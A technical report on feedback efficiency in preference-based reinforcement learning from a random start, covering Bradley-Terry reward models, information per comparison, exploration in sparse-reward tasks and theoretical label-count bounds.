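# Feedback efficiency and exploration in preference-based reinforcement learning without a behavioral prior

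## How an agent learns from comparisons when it starts from random behavior

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent on a task that nobody can score with a formula, but that people can recognize when it is done well. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behavior and picks the better one, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. A neural network learns from those choices to score behavior, and the agent then practices to raise its score. Researchers had tried the idea on small problems since about 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to deep neural networks, using Atari video games and simulated robots. The same method later became a common stage in training chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

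A chatbot can already write sentences when it starts learning from comparisons, but a robot controller usually starts as a network with random weights. Its first clips may show little more than a machine twitching on the floor, and a person can teach it very little by choosing between two such clips.

### The parts of the problem

Suppose a simulated four-legged robot has to learn to walk. The program that controls it is called the agent. At each time step, the agent receives a state, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, and sends back an action, which is a torque for each joint. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given state. In current work, the policy is a neural network.

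In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment answers every action with a reward, a single number for that step. For the walking robot it might be forward speed. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward received now. Training changes the policy's weights to increase the expected return.

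In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent receives no reward. Instead, it has a teacher, either a person or a program, that compares two segments at a time. A segment, or clip, is a short run of consecutive states and actions. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps in their robot tasks. They found that when clips were much shorter, raters spent their time working out what was happening.

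### The loop

Training then goes round a loop:

1. The agent acts in its environment and records what happens.
2. The algorithm cuts pairs of segments out of those recordings and sends them to the teacher, who picks the left one or the right one, calls it a tie, or says "can't tell".
3. A second network, the reward model, adjusts its weights until its scores agree with the teacher's answers so far. Ties count as half a vote for each clip, and the algorithm throws the "can't tell" answers away.
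4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score at each step standing in for the missing reward. Then it acts again, with a changed policy.

Christiano and colleagues ran these processes in parallel, with the output of each going to the next. Later systems mostly alternate between fitting the reward model and training the policy, as the test system in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still does.

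The teacher has to keep comparing clips throughout training because a better policy reaches states that no early clip contained, and the reward model's scores there are guesses until someone compares clips of them. The policy determines which clips the teacher sees, the teacher's answers shape the reward model, and the reward model shapes the next policy. An agent that already does roughly the right thing produces informative clips from the first round, whereas the early clips of an agent that behaves at random give the reward model very little to learn from.

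### From a choice to a score

The reward model outputs a number and the teacher outputs a choice, so the method needs a bridge between the two. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model's score at one time step. The predicted chance that the teacher prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ² is

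$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the first exponential gives $1/(1+e^{-d})$, the logistic function of the difference $d$ between the two totals, so the chance depends only on that difference.

To fit the scores, the algorithm minimizes the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons in the database:

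$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\, m \log p + (1-m) \log (1-p) \,\big]$$

Here p is the predicted chance that the teacher prefers the first clip, and the label (m, 1 − m) records the actual answer: (1, 0) if the teacher chose the first clip, (0, 1) for the second, (½, ½) for a tie.

Suppose the teacher compares two very short clips of four steps each. The reward model scores the steps of clip 1 at 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, a total of 2.0, and those of clip 2 at 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, a total of 1.0. The predicted chance that the teacher prefers clip 1 is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$ = 7.39/10.11, or about 73%. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.31 if the teacher picks clip 1 and −log 0.269 = 1.31 if the teacher picks clip 2.

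An unexpected answer produces a larger correction than an expected one. The slope of the loss with respect to each total has a magnitude of 0.27 after the expected answer and 0.73 after the unexpected one. Suppose the teacher picks clip 2, and the algorithm can change the two totals directly, with a step size of 0.5. Clip 1 falls from 2.0 to 1.63, clip 2 rises from 1.0 to 1.37, and the predicted chance that the teacher prefers clip 1 drops from 73% to 57%. Because the formula uses only totals, all four steps of clip 2 get the same upward push, even if the teacher liked the clip for one good stride in its third step. The algorithm needs other comparisons to identify which step was responsible.

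The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to the score of every step in both clips doesn't change the predicted preference, provided the clips are equally long. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same formula and loss, describes an equivalence class of many reward functions that would produce exactly the same answers, so comparisons cannot distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the scores to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the agent on them.

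Bradley-Terry may not describe real people well. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) treats the logistic curve as one of several ways to turn a difference in reward into a probability. People also make mistakes. Under the plain formula, when the total rewards of two clips differ by 10, the chance that a person picks the worse clip is about 1 in 22,000, so a single wrong click produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the loss from such a click at about 3.

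Experimenters often replace the person comparing clips with a simulated teacher, a program that chooses between them using the task's true reward, which is hidden from the agent. Early simulated teachers never made mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, includes less perfect ones that choose with a degree of randomness set by a constant, give more weight to the end of a clip, sometimes give the wrong answer to imitate a person's slip, or skip a pair when neither clip shows anything good.

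### New experience and stored experience

The "ordinary reinforcement learning" in step 4 of the loop covers two families of algorithm. An on-policy algorithm improves the policy using only experience from the current policy, so it discards that experience and collects more once the policy changes. An off-policy algorithm can learn from experience produced by any policy, including the agent's own earlier versions.

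Off-policy algorithms store their experience in a replay buffer. Each entry is one transition: a state, the action taken, the reward, the next state, and a flag for whether the episode ended. The algorithm trains on random batches of entries and drops the oldest ones when the buffer is full. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons for using a replay buffer. The agent can learn from each transition many times, and random sampling breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive transitions, which can make a network's training unstable. It also warns that very old entries may come from a policy quite unlike the current one, and that with neural networks there is no guarantee that training on them is harmless.

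When the reward is learned, the rewards stored in the buffer go out of date. Each one was computed by the reward model at the time, and the model changes after the next batch of answers. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy methods because they cope better with a changing reward, although these methods use experience once and then discard it. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, instead kept the buffer and recomputed every stored reward each time the reward model changed, a step called relabeling.

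### What a random start lacks

A behavioral prior is a starting policy that already behaves sensibly because it learned to imitate people. Language models have one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) began with a copy of GPT-2, which had learned to predict the next word of text from the web. To get cheerful continuations of a story, they showed labelers four continuations and asked which was best. The continuations were already in readable English, so even the first answers were about cheerfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the language-model side of the field, lists this starting point as a basic difference from standard reinforcement learning, where the policy starts from random weights.

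A randomly initialized controller sends torques that have nothing to do with walking. In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues describe two resulting problems. The agent visits few kinds of state, so the clips lack variety, and its behavior is incoherent, so the human teacher has trouble judging it. The first problem is poor coverage, where coverage means how much probability the policy that collects the data gives to the situations and behaviors that matter for the task. If the robot never gets to its feet, no pair of clips can show the teacher a good step next to a bad one.

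Language-model training usually uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to its pretrained version. The penalty subtracts $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$ from the reward for giving output $y$ to prompt $x$, where π is the model in training, ρ is the pretrained model and β sets the penalty's strength. This keeps the model producing text that was already likely under ρ, where the reward model's scores can be trusted. The penalty doesn't suit a controller that starts from random behavior, because that behavior isn't worth staying close to.

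The prior can't explain all of the difference in label counts between robots and chatbots, because their tasks also differ in structure. Lambert points out that a language model in standard RLHF gets one prompt, gives one response and receives one score for the whole response, while a robot makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next.

Here, "behavioral prior" means only a prior learned from human behavior. Robotics papers, including the PEBBLE paper in its review of earlier work, also use the term for what an agent learns by exploring on its own, without labels or human examples. In this report, such exploration is one possible substitute for a behavioral prior.

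### Three costs

An algorithm can be efficient in its use of labels, environment steps or computation. Labels are the comparisons the teacher answers. Environment steps are the actions the agent takes, which are quick to collect in a simulator but slow on a physical robot. Wu and Sun treat the three separately, as query, statistical and computational complexity, but much of the literature is less precise and may use "sample efficiency" to mean labels in one sentence and steps in the next.

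Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017 that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. This much-quoted figure measures labels relative to steps, but it is easily confused with the total number of labels. For the Atari games, 5,500 comparisons, each with two clips of 25 time steps, cover roughly 275,000 of the run's 50 million steps, or about 0.55%. A run twice as long with the same number of comparisons would halve the percentage.

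In the Atari experiments, about 5,000 labels took some five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for the run cost about $25. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concludes that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion is fair for Atari, where contractors could judge clips after playing the game for five minutes. It is much less fair for a task that only an expert can judge, or for someone who wants to teach a robot at home in an evening.

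The remedies for a random start mostly trade one resource for another. Exploring before asking for any comparisons uses environment steps to save labels, and relabeling a large buffer uses computation. Feedback efficiency is how well the agent performs for a given number of labels. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues measure it by fixing the number of comparisons and dividing the agent's return by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. A score of 1 means that the two agents performed equally well, regardless of how many steps or how much computation they used.

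The evidence needs to show how many extra labels an agent requires when it starts from random behavior without a prior, and how far other methods can reduce that number.

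## Calculations of what one comparison can reveal

Comparisons of random behavior can waste a teacher's time for two reasons. The two clips may differ so little that the teacher's choice is nearly random, and asking more questions reduces this noise. Or neither clip may contain any states that matter to the task, so even a perfect teacher has no basis for choosing. In that case, the agent has to behave differently to reach those states.

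### Bits in a noisy answer

Suppose the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model and the learner assigns probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses about the reward. Clip 1's total reward is higher than clip 2's by d under hypothesis A and lower by d under hypothesis B. The teacher then picks one of the clips.

The usual unit for what the learner gains is the bit, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. If the teacher picks clip 1 with probability p, the unpredictability of the answer, called its entropy, is

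$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a comparison's answer is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely (p = ½) and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) calculate the value of a question as the current entropy of its answer minus the entropy that would remain, on average, for someone who knew the right hypothesis.

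The learner gives each answer a 50% chance, so the first entropy is 1 bit. If d = 0.1, someone who knew that A was right would expect the teacher to pick clip 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, or 52.5%, and the entropy of that answer is 0.998 bits. The difference, about 0.002 bits, is the information the comparison provides. If d = 3, the teacher picks the better clip 95% of the time, the second entropy drops to 0.28 bits, and the comparison provides about 0.72 bits, or 400 times as much.

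Repeating a question improves reliability only slowly. If the teacher's errors are independent, the learner needs about 1,100 answers at d = 0.1 for the majority to be right 95% of the time, whereas a single answer is that reliable at d = 3. For small differences, each answer carries roughly 0.18d² bits of information, so a difference half as large needs four times as many answers. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that no way of combining the answers improves on this scaling.

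Differences here are in units of the teacher's consistency. When two clips differ by 1, the teacher picks the better one 73% of the time, regardless of the task's own reward scale. If a person would struggle to say which of two clips of a robot twitching on the floor was better, the difference between them is close to 0.

### Unpredictable answers that reveal nothing

An answer can be as unpredictable as possible and still carry no information about the reward. When a teacher compares a clip with itself, the learner expects a 50–50 answer, which has one bit of entropy. Someone who knew the true reward would expect the same, so the information gained, which is the difference between the two entropies, is zero. For this reason, Houlsby and colleagues criticize algorithms that ask the question with the least predictable answer, since these can keep returning to cases where the answer is inherently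 noisy.

A teacher's answer can be close to a coin toss even when one clip is much better than the other. In Xing's model the teacher's log-odds are βd, where d is the difference in quality between the clips and β measures how well a teacher with limited attention notices it. The answer is a coin toss if d is zero, which Xing calls "hard because close". It is nearly a coin toss if d is large but β is close to zero, which Xing calls "hard because hidden". When βd is small, a teacher who is half as attentive has to give about four times as many answers to provide the same information.

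Xing has chatbot responses in mind, but robots have hidden differences too. Christiano and colleagues used simulated robots whose standard rewards include a penalty for large torques. They removed the penalty because a person watching a clip can't see torques. The answers alone don't let the learner distinguish a small difference from a hidden one, because only the product βd affects the odds.

### How much better, as well as which is better

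So far the learner has only had to identify the better clip. It must also estimate how much better that clip is, because an agent has to trade off goals such as speed and staying upright.

Suppose that the reward has a single unknown weight θ, and that two clips differ by x in the one feature it multiplies, say x meters of forward travel. The teacher picks the clip with more travel with probability p = σ(θx), where σ is the logistic function. Write y = 1 if the teacher does so and y = 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is $y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$. Because p changes with θ at the rate $x\,p(1-p)$, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ simplifies to $x(y-p)$. Fisher information, the standard measure of how sharply data pin down a number, is the average square of that slope. The average of $(y-p)^2$ is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1−p), so

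$$I(\theta) = x^2\,p(1-p)$$

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the multi-feature version of this formula to choose which pairs of chatbot responses people should label.

As the clips become more different, x² grows, but p(1−p) shrinks because the answer becomes more predictable. With θ = 1, x is also the difference in total reward, and their product peaks where x·tanh(x/2) = 2, at x ≈ 2.4. The table lists this product beside the bits from the earlier calculation. The last column uses the approximation that the standard error of the estimate after n answers is $1/\sqrt{nI}$.

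| Difference x | Chance of the expected answer | Bits about which clip is better | Fisher information about θ | Answers for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.59 | 0.44 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 | 0.17 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.999 | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

A comparison at x = 10 shows which clip is better but gives almost no information about how much better it is. Shen and colleagues liken such pairs to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner. If the teacher never errs, the size of the gap has no effect on the answer. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. A reward model can learn the difference in size only if other pairs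 in its training data involve the values in between.

*Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) studies players instead of clips, under the same model. It finds that the closest opponents are the most informative, with information falling exponentially as the gap in skill grows. This is compatible with the first row of the table, though it seems to contradict it, because the unknowns differ. Each player has a separate unknown skill, so x is always 1 and only p(1−p) varies. A reward model applies the same weights to every clip, so comparing two clips that match in a feature reveals nothing about that feature's weight.

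### States that no clip shows

For a random agent, x is often exactly zero in the features that matter most. If the robot never stands up, the Fisher information about the weight on good steps stays at zero no matter how many answers are collected.

The effect is strongest when the reward comes only at the end of a chain of correct choices. Suppose a run has ten steps with four possible actions at each, and the agent earns a reward only if it chooses correctly at every step. A random run succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If the teacher compares 500 pairs of random runs, the chance that any of the 1,000 runs succeeds is about 0.1%, so the teacher will almost certainly answer "tie" every time.

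Five hundred is a realistic number of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues began their Atari training with that many, using clips from an untrained policy. Their contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, so 500 answers amount to 25 to 42 minutes of work.

The ties rule out very little. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of ten choices, so identifying the right one takes 20 bits. A thousand failed runs exclude at most 1,000 sequences, or 0.0014 bits of information.

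Researchers build tasks like this to test exploration methods. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) includes a 20-step "combination lock" in which random actions reach the reward about once in a million tries. *Curious Explorer* (2021) uses a task that looks more forgiving because mistakes aren't fatal. One action in four moves the agent a step forward, and the other three move it a step back. The paper rates a depth of 5 as very easy and a depth of 20 as hard. The gambler's-ruin formula from probability theory shows why. After its first step forward on a 5-step path, a random agent reaches the end before slipping back to the start about once in 121 tries. The odds fall to about once in 30,000 tries with 10 steps and once in 1.7 billion with 20.

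A behavioral prior greatly changes these numbers. If the agent in the ten-choice task makes each choice correctly half of the time, one run in 1,024 succeeds, and the teacher's 1,000 clips contain about one success. If it makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, 35% of its runs succeed, and about 227 of the 500 pairs contain one success and one failure, even though the teacher is no better and answers the same number of questions.

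The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a similar danger for an agent that learns how its environment works. A mistake about a state the agent rarely visits hardly affects the measured error, but it may be what makes a policy bad. The monograph's remedy is to explore with a set of policies that together reach every reachable state.

### What an error-free teacher hides

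A simulated teacher that never makes mistakes gives answers without noise. It picks the better of two twitches whether their rewards differ by 0.1 or by 0.0001, and in the two-hypothesis example each answer gives a full bit of information. In B-Pref, the constant that sets a teacher's randomness is a factor β that multiplies the reward difference. Lee and colleagues let β go to infinity for the error-free teacher and set it to 1 for the noisy one. An experiment with the error-free teacher can make comparisons of random behavior look far more useful than they would be with a person answering.

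In the Atari racing game Enduro, for example, points accumulate with the speed of the car, so two very similar clips can differ by a single point. The simulated teacher in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments still picked a winner in such cases, where a person would probably have called many of the pairs a tie. Despite these labels, the reward model failed to learn the fine distinctions, but it did pick up important events such as crashes.

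Even a teacher with perfect judgment cannot rank two clips that both score zero, because zero multiplied by any β is still zero. Ibarz and colleagues report a high proportion of ties in games with sparse rewards, such as Private Eye, even though their simulated teacher made no mistakes. Experiments with an error-free teacher can therefore still show the harm from missing states, if the task has states that a random agent fails to reach.

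B-Pref's tasks do little to test this. Lee and colleagues chose tasks with dense rewards, which the agent receives for partial progress, partly because sparse rewards add a separate exploration problem. A good score on such a task with an error-free teacher may understate both disadvantages of a random start.

### Bits per hour

Ibarz and colleagues describe preferences as an inefficient way of getting information from people, "providing only a few hundred bits per hour per human". They assume 750 labels an hour, and a choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so the maximum is 750 bits an hour. They also observed that people mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs. An answer carries at most 0.71 bits if it is wrong 5% of the time, and at most 0.53 if it is wrong 10% of the time. This lowers the maximum to between 400 and 535 bits an hour, which fits their estimate. With a "tie" button,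 an answer can carry up to 1.58 bits, but only if people use all three answers equally often and without error.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of Christiano and colleagues' work, describes the roughly 900 answers used to teach a simulated robot to backflip as "around 900 individual bits of feedback". This is an upper limit because it assumes that each answer provided a full bit. If the person made mistakes as often as Ibarz and colleagues' annotators did, the 900 answers contained at most 480 to 640 bits.

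All of these figures assume ideally chosen pairs. If every pair instead has a difference of 0.1, an hour of comparing clips provides at most 1.4 bits, little more than one error-free yes-or-no answer.

Data on real choices suggest a value in between. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tests how well different formulas predict 1,812 human preferences when the reward is known. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.69. A formula based on the total reward of each clip lowers the loss to 0.62, and one based on regret, meaning how far the behavior in a clip falls short of the best possible, lowers it to 0.57. In bits, these improvements are about 0.1 and 0.18 per answer, or roughly 80 and 130 bits an hour at the rate of 750 labels. The true values could be higher, since people may have been responding to something that neither formula captures. The better score for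 regret also suggests that people don't simply add up the rewards in a clip, although the calculations here assume they do.

### Why random clips can still teach something

The bits-per-answer calculation is done separately for each pair, but a reward model generalizes, so weak evidence from different pairs adds up. In the one-weight example, 500 pairs with x = 0.1 give a total Fisher information of 1.25 and a standard error of 0.9 for a weight whose true value is 1. This estimate is poor but much better than 500 separate guesses, each with a 52.5% chance of being right. With x = 2.4, 500 pairs would reduce the standard error to 0.07.

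A reward model can even generalize to states that no clip contains. A twitching robot sometimes shuffles forward a little, and from such clips the model might learn that forward motion is good and score walking highly before the robot has ever walked. But the model can also extrapolate wrongly, and no comparison will have tested its scores for those states.

Ties are also more useful in practice than in the ten-choice example. Christiano and colleagues write that ties give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common. They compared clips instead of single states, so ties never made up a large majority of their data. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that an "About Equal" option improved learning in simulations. The paper gives two possible reasons: the option reduced the number of wrong answers, and the "About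 Equal" answers were themselves informative.

How often random clips tie depends heavily on what the teacher gives credit for. If the teacher in the ten-choice task prefers whichever run got further before its first mistake, 40% of random pairs have a winner, so 500 comparisons yield about 200 preferences instead of almost certainly none. People sometimes give such partial credit without a formula. Christiano and colleagues found that people judging Enduro clips tended to reward any progress toward passing other cars. An agent trained on the game's own score with the same kind of algorithm rarely passed a car by random exploration, and the agent trained on people's judgments outperformed it.

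Partial credit can also backfire. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The reward models trained on their answers contained what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behavior.

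## Proofs about how many comparisons are needed

Most theorems about label counts have the same form. If the task, the teacher and the learner meet certain assumptions, then after N comparisons the algorithm will, with probability at least 1 − δ, have an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. N usually grows as 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many comparisons. The notation Õ(·) drops constants and logarithmic factors, so a bound written this way shows how the count grows with the difficulty of the task but isn't enough to estimate how many labels are needed.

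Other theorems bound the regret, which is the total return lost over T rounds of training compared with running the best policy from the start. If regret grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

Most of these bounds contain a quantity κ, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve, p(1−p), that the learner could meet. If the total rewards of two runs can differ by at most D, then

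$$\kappa = 2 + e^{D} + e^{-D}$$

which is about 5 for D = 1, 150 for D = 5 and 22,000 for D = 10. The theory usually has the teacher compare whole runs (trajectories) of H steps instead of short clips, so D can be large.

### Learning from scratch

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believe was the first regret guarantee for this kind of learning. They assume that the numbers of states, S, and actions, A, are finite, that a run's total reward is the sum of its rewards at each step, and that the probability of preferring one run to another rises linearly, rather than logistically, with the difference in their total rewards.

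Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over how the environment works and another over the reward of each action in each state. In each round it makes two independent draws of an environment and a reward function from these distributions, computes the best policy for each draw, runs both policies and asks the teacher which run was better. While the learner is uncertain, the two draws tend to differ, and so do the runs. Each answer carries information only about what the two runs did differently, but the regret counts the shortfall of both. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that the average loss eventually goes to zero, but they give no number of labels by which the policy is good.

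Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, give a finite count. They place an interface between the teacher and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. The interface runs the random policy once and keeps that run, τ₀, as a fixed reference.
2. It maintains the set of all reward functions that fit the answers so far.
3. When the learning algorithm needs the reward of a new run τ, the interface checks whether the functions in the set roughly agree on how much better τ is than τ₀. If they do, it returns that number without asking anyone.
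4. If they disagree, it asks the teacher to compare τ with τ₀ many times, turns the share of wins into a reward difference by inverting the logistic curve, and discards the functions that no longer fit.

The learning algorithm needs no more runs than it would with the true reward. The number of comparisons is

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{g(\epsilon)^2}\right)$$

Here d measures the complexity of the reward (for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, it is about the number of features), and g(ε) is how much error in the rewards the learning algorithm can tolerate. Wang and colleagues stress that the number of comparisons doesn't grow with the number of runs, but it can still be larger. For a task with finitely many states, where the teacher compares single actions, their bounds are H³SA/ε² runs and κ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and κ = 5, that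 is 1,000 comparisons per run, ignoring constants. Many of those comparisons repeat the same question, and the proof treats the answers as independent, which is implausible when they all come from one person.

The fixed reference also makes comparisons less informative as the agent improves, because the agent's runs beat the random one almost every time and the answers fall on the flat part of the logistic curve.

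Wu and Sun avoid this by comparing each new policy with the one from the round before. They also point out that Christiano and colleagues compared two runs of the same policy, which become nearly identical as the policy becomes less random. Wu and Sun's algorithm adds random noise to its estimates of the reward and of future returns, with more noise where it has less data. It then acts as if the noisy estimates were true, which leads it to explore where it has little data. It asks the teacher to compare a pair of runs only if reward functions drawn at random from its current distribution differ enough on that pair. Unlike earlier methods with comparable guarantees, it doesn't search through all possible policies, so it runs in a reasonable time. However, it assumes a linear MDP, in which both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in d features that the learner is given in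 advance.

### Exploring first and asking afterward

An agent that starts from random behavior has two things to learn: how its environment works and what the teacher wants. Only the second requires labels. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this observation into an algorithm with four stages:

1. The agent explores without any reward until it has a model of the environment that is accurate for every policy it might later consider.
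2. Using the model, it picks N pairs of policies, each time choosing the two whose expected features differ most in directions that the earlier pairs left untested.
3. It runs each pair once and sends all N comparisons to the teacher together.
4. It fits the reward to the answers and computes the best policy for that reward.

The number of trajectory pairs and the number of labels then separate:

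$$N_{\text{runs}} = \tilde O\left(\frac{S^2 A d + \kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}\right), \qquad N_{\text{labels}} = \tilde O\left(\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

With 1,000 states, 4 actions, 10 reward features and κ = 5, S²Ad is 40 million and κ²d² is 2,500, so the agent needs about 16,000 times as many runs as labels. Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the number of runs and leaves the number of labels unchanged. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, which requires a label for every pair it runs, needs the larger number of both runs and labels.

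This is the clearest theoretical case for label-free exploration. Starting from a random policy takes many environment steps, but it need not take many labels. PEBBLE also explores for variety before collecting any preference labels, though without a theoretical guarantee.

The result depends heavily on d, so the learner has to know in advance a short list of features that determines the reward. If each action in each state has its own unrelated reward, d is 4,000 in the example, and κ²d² rises from 2,500 to 400 million. The full label bound also contains at least the fourth power of H, which is another factor of 100 million for a 100-step run, so the bound is too large to use for planning a labeling budget. The search for the most different pair of policies in stage 2 also has no known efficient solution in general.

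Zhan and colleagues also look for a way to avoid κ's exponential growth with the total reward in a long run. The teacher instead sees one state and two possible actions, and judges which would turn out better if every later action were optimal. κ then depends only on how much reward one wrong action can lose. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps with up to 1 point per step, but the agent can recover from any single mistake with a loss of at most 3 points. The exponent in κ drops from 100 to 3, and κ is about 22. However, the teacher has to know what optimal behavior would look like from that state, which is difficult for someone watching a robot make a small movement. People do seem to sometimes judge this way, since regret predicts their choices better than total reward does.

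### Randomized exploration with chosen comparisons

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) combine random noise with deliberate choice of pairs. They drop the requirement that the environment be linear, but the reward must still be linear, meaning a weighted sum of known features φ with unknown weights θ.

Their basic algorithm repeats four steps. It fits θ to the answers so far, then draws a random θ̃ from a bell-shaped distribution around that estimate. The distribution is widest in the directions the comparisons have tested least. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for θ̃. The agent runs this policy and the previous one, and the teacher compares the two runs.

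A variant for pure exploration centers the draw on zero instead of on the estimate. The agent then ignores what it has learned about the task and pursues random goals in the directions that remain uncertain. It may perform very badly during training, but it ends with an ε-optimal policy after Õ(κd³/ε²) comparisons. The table compares this bound with the earlier results, in the form Schlaginhaufen and colleagues quote. The last column uses d = 10, κ = 150 and ε = 1. Because the bounds omit constants, only the ratios between its values are meaningful.

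| Algorithm | Comparisons needed | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | κ²d³/ε² | 22,500,000 |
| Zhan and colleagues | κ²d²/ε² | 2,250,000 |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, pure exploration | κd³/ε² | 150,000 |

The regret of the ordinary version grows as √(κd³T), whereas Wu and Sun's bound is d³√(κT).

The basic algorithm requests a comparison in every round, though many of these comparisons add little information. An improved version first collects a batch of pairs without requesting any comparisons, then uses a rule from experimental design to choose which pairs to compare. For each pair of runs, x is the difference between their feature totals. The algorithm keeps a matrix V, the sum of $xx^\top$ over all the pairs compared so far plus a small starting value. The determinant of V measures how thoroughly the comparisons have covered the directions in feature space, and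 a new comparison multiplies the determinant by $1 + x^\top V^{-1} x$.

Suppose the two features are speed and uprightness, and V has 9 on its diagonal for speed and 1 for uprightness, because most earlier pairs differed in speed. A pair that differs by 2 in speed would multiply the determinant by 1 + 4/9 = 1.44. A pair that differs by 1 in uprightness would multiply it by 1 + 1/1 = 2, so the algorithm picks that pair. The calculation uses only the features, so the algorithm can choose the whole batch before the teacher answers anything. It stops choosing once the determinant reaches the value that labeling every pair once would have given. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T, and several people can label a batch at the same time.

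This rule does not account for how little very unequal pairs reveal about a weight. For example, a pair that differs by 10 in uprightness would multiply the determinant by 101. The factor κ in the bound accounts for this loss of information. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that weighting pairs by the slope of the curve would remove κ from the confidence region, but that κ would then reappear in the regret bound.

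Choosing pairs well doesn't help in the worst case, so it can save labels only on easier tasks. Sekhari and colleagues proved in 2023 that an algorithm with regret of order √T can need a number of labels proportional to T. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested for savings on a simulated cart that must balance a pole, with a simulated teacher. Over ten runs, all versions of their algorithm did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, and the version with experimental design used far fewer comparisons. But cart-pole is an easy test for exploration, because even random pushes produce examples of the pole both upright and falling.

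### Starting from a reference policy

Theorems about language models begin from a trained model π_ref that already assigns some probability to good responses. There is no environment to learn, only a response y to write for each prompt x. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is

$$\pi^*_\beta(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the quality of the start by the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the probabilities that the target and the reference give to any response:

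$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

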